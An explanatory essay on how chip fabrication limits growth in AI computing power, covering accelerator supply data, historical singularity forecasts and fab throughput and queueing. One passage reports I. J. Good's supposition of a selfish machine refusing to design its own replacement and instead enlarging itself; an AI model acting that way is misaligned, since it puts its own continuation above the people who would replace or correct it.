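# Chip Fabrication and the Limits of Growth in Computing Power

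## What decides how much computing power the world adds each year?

Computing power, often shortened to "compute", is the rate at which machines can do arithmetic. Training and running an AI model takes vast numbers of multiplications and additions. Companies do most of this work on AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. Most designers own no factories, and one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly every leading accelerator.

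### From wafer to accelerator

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines lay down a film of material, print a pattern over it with light and etch away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print with it. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has a name such as "5 nm" or "3 nm", though the names no longer give the size of any particular feature.

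A finished wafer carries many copies of one circuit, each on its own rectangle of silicon, called a die. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its data on chip components. Some dies are wasted because they have defects, and the share that works is called the yield.

Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight more. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places logic dies, which do the calculating, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes as dense enough for connections that ordinary packaging cannot provide. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung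 and Micron, make the memory. A logic die adds nothing to the world's computing power until it is packaged with memory, so a shortage at any of these stages can hold back the rest.

### Factors that multiply

The output of this whole chain comes down to one line:

**computing power added per year = wafers per year × working chips per wafer × performance per chip**

This identity is true by definition and predicts nothing. It is useful for keeping track of the factors, since anyone who expects computing power to grow faster or slower must expect at least one of them to change.

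Suppose fabs devote 100,000 wafers a year to accelerators, get 30 working chips from each wafer, and each chip provides one unit of computing power. They add 3 million units that year. The next year they process 20% more wafers, get 10% more working chips from each, and make each chip 50% faster. They add 120,000 × 33 × 1.5, or 5.94 million units. Yearly output nearly doubles, although no factor grows by more than 50%, because the gains multiply (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.98). After five years of such gains, yearly output is about 30 times as large. If the supply of wafers stops growing and the other gains continue, growth slows, but yearly output is still about 12 times as large after five years.

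Only the wafers that become AI chips count here. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so for a while AI chip designers can gain wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, without any new fabs. The factors also trade off against each other. A designer can raise performance per chip by putting more silicon into each one, but then each wafer yields fewer chips. Nvidia's B200 outperforms its predecessor, the H100, partly because it has two large dies instead of one.

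### Stock and flow

The identity gives a flow, the computing power that the industry adds in a year. The stock is all the computing power that is installed and still working. Writers sometimes quote the growth rate of one as if it were the growth rate of the other, but the two rates can differ.

If the world starts with 10 units of computing power and factories add 10 more each year, the stock grows by 100% in the first year (to 20). Over the next three years it grows by 50% (to 30), 33% (to 40) and 25% (to 50). The growth rate falls even though factory output stays constant, because the same addition is made to a larger base.

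Growth slows further because chips wear out and have to be replaced. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip lasts five years, a steady flow of 10 units a year builds a stock of at most 50, after which new chips only replace old ones. For the stock to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, the flow has to grow at that rate too.

When yearly output grows by a constant factor *g*, the total stock of computing power settles at *g*/(*g* − 1) times the latest year's output, the sum of the series 1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² and so on. With *g* at 2.5, close to the recent pace, the stock is 1.67 times the latest year's output. Chips less than a year old supply 60% of all computing power, and chips less than two years old supply 84%. Retiring old chips has little effect on the total at that pace, because output five years ago was about 1% of this year's.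 Epoch AI's totals don't account for retirements, which would start to matter if growth slowed sharply.

Epoch AI's data track chip sales. Chips start running in data centers some time after they are sold, so the computing power in use at any moment is somewhat below the total sold.

### Units of computing power

Computing power is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP/s figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits each number uses. As a rough rule, a chip works twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so a designer can advertise a doubling that comes only from less precise arithmetic.

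Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database of accelerator shipments, avoids this problem by using each chip's peak speed at 8 bits. It divides that speed by the speed of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, to express each chip in H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

This compares specifications on paper. Chips also differ in memory and software stability, and Epoch AI warns that an H100e from one maker may do more or less useful work than one from another. The choice of measure can also change the growth rate considerably. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of its findings up to November 2026, computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times in a year, while an index of capacity for running AI agents, which also accounts for memory and communication between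 chips, grew 4.6 times.

Companies more often talk in gigawatts. A gigawatt of AI chips is the number that fills a data center drawing one gigawatt of electricity. Such a data center draws roughly twice the combined power rating of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. The table below applies that rule to the ratings Epoch AI lists for three generations of Nvidia chips. The last two columns are simple arithmetic.

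| Chip | Power rating | H100e per chip | Chips in a 1 GW data center | Computing power of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 0.32 | 1.25 million | 0.40 million H100e |
| H100 | 700 W | 1 | 0.71 million | 0.71 million H100e |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 0.42 million | 1.04 million H100e |

A gigawatt powers only a third as many B200s as A100s, but those B200s do about 2.6 times as much computing. Growth in gigawatts therefore understates growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI, the only leading AI developer to have published its capacity over time in electrical terms, went from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its power roughly tripled each year while its computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, grew about fourfold. The difference is consistent with the improvement in leading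 chips, which do about 40% more computing per watt each year (3 × 1.4 = 4.2).

### How fast computing power has been growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia was selling H100s to meet the first rush of demand after ChatGPT, it grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year.

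That is the growth rate of the flow. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. The stock grew faster than the flow because the flow had risen so steeply before then that the stock was still catching up.

It is hard to say whether growth is now slowing. An earlier Epoch AI fit to sales from 2022 to 2025 gave growth of 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), but that period includes the 2023 surge. An older Epoch AI series, for Nvidia chips alone, shows total installed computing power growing about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Compared with that, growth of 2.5 times a year looks more like a return to the usual pace than a slump. Epoch AI does see some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin,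 which had no recorded sales by July 2026.

All these figures are based on estimates. Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and prices. In most of its 90% intervals for particular chips, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Revisions can also be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

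Better chips contributed more to the growth than additional chips did, according to a rough estimate from the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales table, which lists both units and H100e for each model. The estimate excludes Amazon because of that revision. The other four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei) sold about 4.9 million chips in the first three quarters of 2024 and 6.3 million in the same months of 2025, or 1.3 times as many. The computing power of those chips rose from 3.0 million to 8.7 million H100e, or 2.9 times as much, so the average chip sold became about 2.2 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide growth between factors that multiply, more chips account for about a quarter of the growth and better chips for the rest. Within 2025, unit sales stayed close to 2 million a quarter from the first quarter to the third, while the computing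 power sold rose by 44%.

That split varies by company and period. Those months included Nvidia's changeover from the H100's generation to the B200's, and a changeover sharply raises the average chip's performance. By contrast, Epoch AI's count shows that the number of Google TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's partner in producing them, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, so most of that growth came from volume. Over longer periods the shares look more even. The performance of leading chips has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and if total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the number of chips also has to grow about 1.6 times a year. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis of a related quantity, the computing that goes into training AI models, which attributed about 40%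 of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training.

The sales data count finished accelerators, so they do not distinguish an increase in wafers from an increase in usable chips per wafer. Some of the improvement per chip in these figures may also come from chips being larger.

### What a limit can mean

People who disagree about the limits of chip production often have different kinds of limit in mind. One kind is a maximum level of output. If the world had a fixed number of EUV machines, all running around the clock, they could make only so many advanced wafers a year, however much buyers were willing to pay. The computing power added each year could still grow through better yield and performance per chip, until those gains ran out too.

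A limit on the growth rate slows production but doesn't cap the level it can eventually reach. If toolmakers can expand their output by at most 20% a year, for example, wafer production takes almost four years to double. Such a limit matters a great deal to a forecast for 2030 and much less to one for 2060.

The remaining kind of limit is the delay between a decision to expand and the first extra output. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. If demand grows 2.5 times a year, it grows more than sixfold in that time, so a data center sized for today's customers will be far too small when it opens. This delay need not lower growth if companies predict demand well and order early. Foresight does not help when an industry needs its own output to expand. If a set of factories needs two years to make the equipment for a second set like itself, and nobody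 else supplies any, capacity doubles every two years, or grows by about 41% a year, however strong the demand.

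## Why did early writers on the singularity expect computing power to run away?

In this literature, the singularity is a point beyond which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee its results. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word about progress in general, in conversation in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the singularity to machines with greater than human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected those machines to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals.

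Every version of the singularity idea assumes something about hardware, because the machines it predicts would need computers to run on. Some writers assumed only that computers would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. Others assumed that faster computers would speed up the design of the next ones, and computing power runs away only under that assumption.

### A machine that designs machines

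The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

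In the paper, Good discusses hardware mainly as an expense. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend more than a small part of that. He expected computer parts to run about a million times as fast as neurons. But a brain uses vast numbers of neurons at once, so he thought the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its units.

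His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), comes closer to the question of growth. Good imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". In both works he considered a selfish machine that might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that it could instead improve itself by growing larger or acquiring new equipment. He did not say who would make the new equipment or how long that would take. His argument gives no growth rate for either intelligence or computing power, so it is equally consistent with ten years or ten minutes between the stages of an explosion.

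### Forecasts from the falling price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out a schedule. In the early 1970s, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he found that a mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only a theoretical breakthrough. Moravec came to believe that growth in computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

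Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. In a chapter of his 1998 book, he compared the retina's edge and motion detectors with computer programs that do similar work, and concluded that matching the retina would take about 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicts that cheap machines will have this power in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in the book *Mind Children*, he had used a figure of 10¹³ and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

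Vinge relied on the same trend, which he called "an amazingly steady curve", when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered two ways he could be wrong. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which would leave the computers of 1992 short of a brain by a factor of ten billion, or machine minds might be impossible. In either case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He did not discuss the factories that make them.

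In a 2005 talk at the USENIX conference, Vinge softened this forecast of stagnation. He suggested that some kinds of hardware, especially large, simple structures such as memory and signal-processing logic, would probably keep improving after others had levelled off. That was a good guess. Clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, mostly because faster chips ran too hot, while chips made of many repeated units, such as GPUs, kept improving.

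In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described extending the curve backwards by plotting 49 computing devices from the previous century, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology had replaced the one before, so he expected three-dimensional computing to replace flat chips. The curve also steepened. According to his Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine*, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

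Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. A 2004 post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way lists the resulting dates. Computing power equal to one human brain would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, and computing power equal to the whole human race would cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059.

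Consumer graphics cards are a fair test, since both men had cheap machines in mind. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, released in 2017 at a list price of $699, did about 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The RTX 4090, its fastest consumer card in 2023, had a list price of $1,599 and did about 83 trillion operations per second at 32 bits or 660 trillion at 8 bits. That comes to 52 trillion or 413 trillion per $1,000.

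| Forecast | Speed of one brain | Price and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ per second | $1,000 by 2030 | Reached by 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ per second | Cheap machines in the 2020s | In 2023, $1,000 bought four times this speed at 8 bits, or half of it at 32 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | $1,000 in 2023 | In 2023, $1,000 bought 2% of this speed at 8 bits, or 0.3% at 32 bits |

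These are peak speeds, and the prices leave out the rest of the computer, so the comparison, if anything, makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Even allowing for this, Moravec's did well. Kurzweil's would have too if he had used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Such dates depend heavily on that figure, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

He allowed 14, 12 and 10 years for the three steps between his four dates, each a 100,000-fold improvement in computing per dollar (taking the human race as ten billion brains). To keep to those dates, it would have to double every 10 months at first, then every 9, then every 7. The actual pace has been much slower. Epoch AI's estimates for AI hardware suggest gains of roughly 30% to 40% a year, or a doubling every two to three years. At list prices, Nvidia's top consumer card of 2025, the RTX 5090, offered almost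 no more arithmetic per dollar than the RTX 4090 had in 2022.

### Designers that run on their own chips

None of these forecasts needs computers to improve themselves. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which AI began as a field, added that feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His model has two equations:

**d*c*/d*t* = *Rx***

**d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac***

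Here *c* is the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists, scaled so that *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The first equation means that a fixed budget adds more artificial scientists each year as computing gets cheaper, and the second means that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more scientists. Solomonoff set *A* to 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size.

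Together the equations give

**d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R***

The right-hand side contains *c*², so once the community is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. This growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a definite date. If the right-hand side were proportional to *c*, growth would be exponential, with a constant doubling time. Solomonoff calculated that reaching infinity would take 4.6 years with *R* = 1, 11.1 years with *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years with *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold would make the wait less than five times as long.

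He also gave dates. Hardware equal to one brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1 and leads to infinity around 2036.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually mean that the equations have broken down, and he instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years. The weak point, he thought, was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past falls in cost had depended on a series of radically new technologies, and for the ones not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". In an afterthought he suggested that he might have understated the feedback, because many minds' worth of computing inside one machine could work together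 far better than separate people can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, described the same feedback in a few lines of an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced on a mailing list on 18 November 1996. In the opening, which Laurel Papworth quoted on her blog in 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that computing speed doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two years of work, and then that it doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the designers experience them. If the designers are AIs running on the newest computers, they do two years of thinking in one calendar year after the first doubling, and in six months after the second. The intervals of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

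Readers objected at once. One pointed out on the mailing list that humans design computers, and that human minds do not speed up along with the machines. That is true, but Yudkowsky's argument begins when AIs take over the design work, so the objection shows only that the process has not started yet.

### Adding the time it takes to build

The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that developing better hardware takes only thinking time. A computer that thinks a thousand times as fast can finish a chip design in a thousandth of the time, but it still has to wait for a factory to make the chip.

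Suppose each doubling also takes a fixed physical time, τ, for building equipment, making chips and installing them, and that this time does not shrink as the designers speed up. The first *n* doublings then take

**4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + *n*τ years**

The first term is the thinking time, which never adds up to more than four years. The second grows by τ with every doubling and has no upper limit. The table gives the total time in years.

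| Doublings | Increase in speed | τ = 0 | τ = 3 months | τ = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 | 5.1 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.0 | 6.5 | 24.0 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 4.0 | 9.0 | 44.0 |

By the eleventh doubling, two subjective years of thought take 17 hours. With τ at three months, that doubling takes three months and 17 hours, and later ones get even closer to three months. Growth is now roughly an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of τ, and making the designers think faster no longer changes it much.

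The interval between generations would still be at least τ if AIs designed the next generation of chips while a factory made the current one, as chip companies already do. It would then be the longer of the thinking time and the building time instead of their sum.

The example in the table adds τ to two full years of thinking, but the two-year doubling time that Yudkowsky started from must already have included some factory work. The possible acceleration depends on how much of that time was factory work. If half of it was, then τ is one year, ten doublings take 12 years instead of the 20 they take without AI, and progress never becomes more than twice as fast as before. If only a tenth was, progress could become up to ten times as fast.

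A similar limit prevents runaway growth in Solomonoff's model. If computing power per dollar takes at least τ years to double, it grows at most exponentially, and so does the number of artificial scientists a fixed budget can pay for.

In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much faster chips would have improved if Intel's engineers had received computers from ten years in the future. He rejected the idea that progress would speed up in proportion to the computers' speed. But his example only gives the engineers better tools, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if the engineers themselves thought faster.

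### Very large but finite

Other writers who expected enormous growth gave it an upper limit. In the late 1990s, the futurist Anders Sandberg worked out designs for planet-sized computers within the limits of physics. Such a computer needs energy and has to get rid of its heat, and its distant parts can't work closely together because light takes a noticeable time to cross it. Robert Bradbury, a programmer, proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a set of shells around a star that could use at most the star's entire power output. The innermost shell computes with the star's light, and each shell farther out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

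Kurzweil also rejected infinite growth. The mathematical appendix to his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes formulas in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, but he found that hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. He preferred growth roughly in proportion to *W* log *W*, where *W* is the world's knowledge, which makes the logarithm of *W* grow exponentially. Successive doubling times shrink roughly in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Unlike Yudkowsky's series, this one has no finite sum, so *W* becomes enormous but is finite on any given date. However, the formula includes no physical limit, so this growth would also eventually require more matter and energy than exist.

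An upper limit as high as a star's output does little to slow growth before it is reached, so over any period that people plan for, the physical delay τ matters far more. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 58 doublings above one gigawatt. Those doublings would take under 4 years with no physical delay, about 18 years with a τ of three months, and 120 years with a τ of two years.

### Hanson's objection

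In his 1998 paper *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson raised a different difficulty by treating growth as a question of investment. People put off spending only if the return makes up for the wait, so in normal times their impatience determines how much they invest. When a very profitable technology comes along, money flows into it until the best opportunities are gone and the next project earns little more than any other. The economy as a whole then grows only slightly faster.

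Hanson argued that growth becomes explosive only when returns are so high that people want to invest nearly everything they have. A technology can cause this only if it greatly raises the return on even the worst project that investors fund, so it has to improve almost every kind of capital. Without such a technology, he thought, historical trends pointed to a shift to explosive growth in about a century and a half.

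Better computers alone would not meet this condition. Even if chips become a thousand times as good at designing chips, the factory's building, chemicals and electricity may cost as much as before. Hanson's argument is about the whole economy, though, and one industry can grow much faster than the rest for a while by taking a larger share of investment. If spending on computing started at 1% of world output and doubled every two years while the rest of the economy stood still, it would reach 100% in about 13 years. Long before then, further growth would require cheaper chips or a larger economy. A general-purpose AI that could do most kinds of work might also be the sort of broad technology Hanson described, so his criticism applies most strongly to a runaway confined to computers.

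Hanson also joined a mailing-list debate about Vinge's singularity in September 1998, where he and the philosopher Max More disputed Vinge's claims about timing. Vinge had replied that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain can, and that the speedup might make progress look almost vertical. Hal Finney, another participant, added that the simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine. This bears on τ because an engineer who can trust a simulation needs fewer physical tests, but the chips still have to be made in a real factory.

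### Ways around the delay

The most direct reply is that better software can run on existing chips, so the physical delay is close to zero and Yudkowsky's premise is nearly true. But the gains end when programs approach the best that the chips allow. If the first AI designers use 1,000 times as much computing as they need to, software can provide about ten doublings, which by Yudkowsky's arithmetic take just under four years. After that, growth again depends on new hardware. Even this assumes that new software can be tested quickly, but training a large AI model to see whether an idea works can occupy many chips for weeks.

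Machines could also use their extra thinking to speed up the factories. The four-year kind of runaway would return only if the delays kept shrinking fast enough for their total to stay finite. If τ starts at two years and each doubling makes the next delay 20% shorter, the delays add up to 10 years, and the infinite series finishes in 14. If instead τ falls to three months and can't go lower, growth is very fast but still exponential. We can't tell from the series argument which case applies, because that depends on how quickly materials can react, machines can move and builders can work.

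The most radical proposal was to replace the chip factory altogether. Molecular manufacturing, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized, would build products molecule by molecule with machines that could also copy themselves. If such machines doubled in number every day, τ would be one day, and 58 doublings would add only about two months to the four years of thinking. To an observer, that would look much like a singularity. But another reply to Yudkowsky on the mailing list in 1996 had already counted molecular manufacturing as a source of delay. Its writer thought that computer progress was slowing and would eventually reach the limits of printing circuits with light, after which everyone would have to wait for nanotechnology. Chipmakers have since pushed optical printing much further, with EUV light. Nobody has built Drexler's factory, so new computing power still comes from plants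 where a wafer takes months to process.

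## What limits the output of a chip factory?

The number of wafers a fab finishes each month depends on how many machines it has, how fast they work, and how often each wafer has to use them. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, mostly waiting for a machine. This delays the first chips of a new design, but does not by itself limit the fab's monthly output.

### About 70 rounds of printing

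The first layers of a chip form the transistors in the surface of the silicon, and the later ones form the metal wiring that connects them. A machine coats each new film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then shines light onto the resist in the pattern of a mask, which works much like a stencil. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Finally, other machines strip off the remaining resist, clean the wafer and measure the result. The transistor layers also need ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon, and baking in a furnace.

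A 3 nm wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, including about 20 times with EUV light, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The other 50 or so layers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength cannot print the finest patterns in a single exposure. A fab can still make these patterns with DUV by splitting each one across several exposures, but a 7 nm chip made this way takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. By reducing the number of exposures, EUV also eliminates some of the deposition, etching and cleaning that accompany them.

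A wafer may need as many as 1,400 steps, according to a figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, cited in an engineer's article about fab delays on the website EmbeddedRelated. There are 60 to 80 types of machine, according to the same article, so wafers have to visit the same types repeatedly.

Fabs keep machines of the same type in shared groups and send wafers around in lots of 25, so a lot on its fifth layer may be in the same queue as a lot on its sixtieth. If every layer had its own machines, arranged in a line as in a car plant, a breakdown at any one of them would stop every wafer behind it. A machine that only one layer needed might also stand idle for much of the day, which is expensive when an EUV machine costs $180 million or more.

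### The slowest group of machines

The number of wafers that a group of machines can handle follows from four quantities:

**capacity = machines × wafers per hour × uptime ÷ passes per wafer**

Suppose a fab has 40 EUV machines. Patel's rough figures for such machines are 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, which is the share of the time that a machine is fit to run. A 3 nm wafer needs 20 passes, or visits to an EUV machine. The 40 machines can then support 40 × 75 × 0.9 ÷ 20 = 135 finished wafers an hour, or about 99,000 in a month of 730 hours.

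The fab's other machines have capacities of their own. In the table below, the numbers for DUV and etching are invented for illustration.

| Machine group | Machines | Wafers per hour, each | Uptime | Passes per wafer | Capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 40 | 75 | 90% | 20 | 99,000 |
| DUV lithography | 60 | 150 | 90% | 50 | 118,000 |
| Etching | 600 | 20 | 90% | 75 | 105,000 |

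This fab cannot make more than 99,000 wafers a month, because every wafer needs all three groups. EUV lithography is the bottleneck, the group with the highest load relative to its capacity. If it stops for an hour, the whole fab loses an hour of output, whereas etching can use its spare capacity to catch up after a breakdown. It makes sense to make the most expensive machines the bottleneck when planning a fab, because spare capacity costs less elsewhere.

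If the owner buys eight more EUV machines, EUV capacity rises by 20%, to 118,000 wafers a month. But output rises by only 7%, because the etching machines can process only 105,000. Capacity also depends on the chip being made. If the next process node needs 25 EUV passes instead of 20, the original 40 machines can support only 79,000 wafers a month, even though they expose as many wafers per hour as before.

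Output also falls slightly short of wafer starts, because the fab scraps wafers that break or are badly misprocessed. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers and loses 2% finishes 98,000. This loss does not include defective dies on the finished wafers.

### Wafers in process

For any factory running steadily, three averages obey a relation that J. D. C. Little proved in 1961:

**wafers in process = output rate × cycle time**

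By Little's law, a fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of three months has 300,000 wafers in process. The law also holds for a single group of machines, as long as the units match.

*FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000) describes an imaginary fab that can process 500 wafers a week and never has a breakdown or delay. With 500 wafers in process, the cycle time is one week and output is 500 a week. If a backlog raises the number in process to 1,000, each wafer takes two weeks, and with 1,500 it takes three. Output stays at 500 a week because the fab is already at full capacity, so adding wafers only lengthens the wait.

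### Why waiting climbs near full load

The imaginary fab could run at 100% of capacity without queues. In a real one, machines break down, need adjusting between products, and receive wafers at irregular intervals. Furnaces are a common cause of irregular arrivals because they process several lots together. In another of Chance and Robinson's examples, a furnace releases four lots every hour to a machine that takes 15 minutes per lot. The machine has exactly enough capacity, but the lots wait 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, or 22.5 minutes on average.

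Time that a machine spends idle because no lot has arrived is gone for good. A machine with spare capacity can work off the next surge, but a machine that must run all the time to keep up never can. For one machine that receives lots at random, standard queueing theory gives

**time at the machine ÷ processing time = 1 + (1 + *c*²) × *ρ* ÷ 2(1 − *ρ*)**

Here *ρ* is utilization, the share of available time that the machine is working, and *c* measures how much processing times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). As *ρ* approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the waiting time grows without limit. The table shows the ratio for constant processing times (*c* = 0) and for highly variable ones (*c* = 1). The last column shows the ratio for ten machines that share one queue, calculated with the corresponding formula and again with *c* = 1.

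| Utilization | One machine, constant times | One machine, variable times | Ten machines, variable times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 50.5 | 100 | 10.6 |

A large group does much better because a lot can go to whichever machine is free first. INFICON's *The Three Fundamental Drivers of Fab Cycle Time*, a guide from a company that sells fab software, lists the number of qualified machines as a main influence on cycle time, along with utilization and variability. A machine is qualified for a step if engineers have approved it for that step. If only two of a fab's ten machines are qualified for a particular step, lots at that step wait as they would in a fab with two.

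According to Chance and Robinson, the steep climb starts at about 85% utilization in most fabs, and planners typically allow about 15% idle time on every group of machines. The fab with 40 EUV machines would therefore plan for about 84,000 wafers a month instead of 99,000.

Delays can still reduce output indirectly, because managers decide how long a cycle time they will accept and keep the load low enough to achieve it. In Chance and Robinson's example, a factory that limits cycle time to three times the bare processing time can use about 80% of its maximum capacity if variability is low, but only about 45% if it is very high. Fewer breakdowns and steadier flows, both major aims of automation inside fabs, can therefore raise usable output without new machines.

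### Have longer cycle times cut output?

Cycle time depends mainly on the number of layers. The EmbeddedRelated article gives a figure of one to two days per layer, based on estimates from several fabs. At that pace, the 70 layers of a 3 nm wafer take 10 to 20 weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 figures are similar, with 12 weeks for the average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

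SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment and materials makers, thinks that cycle times have since become much longer and are holding back production. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) puts their growth at 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that would double them in five years. SEMI argues that fabs can therefore process fewer wafers even with the same number of machines and the same utilization.

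By Little's law, doubling the cycle time halves output if the number of wafers in process stays the same. If a fab kept 300,000 wafers in process while its cycle time rose from three months to six, its output would fall from 100,000 finished wafers a month to 50,000. But the number in process can grow, though this requires more storage and ties up more money in unfinished goods. If the fab keeps starting 100,000 wafers a month and its machines can handle them, it will eventually have 600,000 in process and again finish 100,000 a month.

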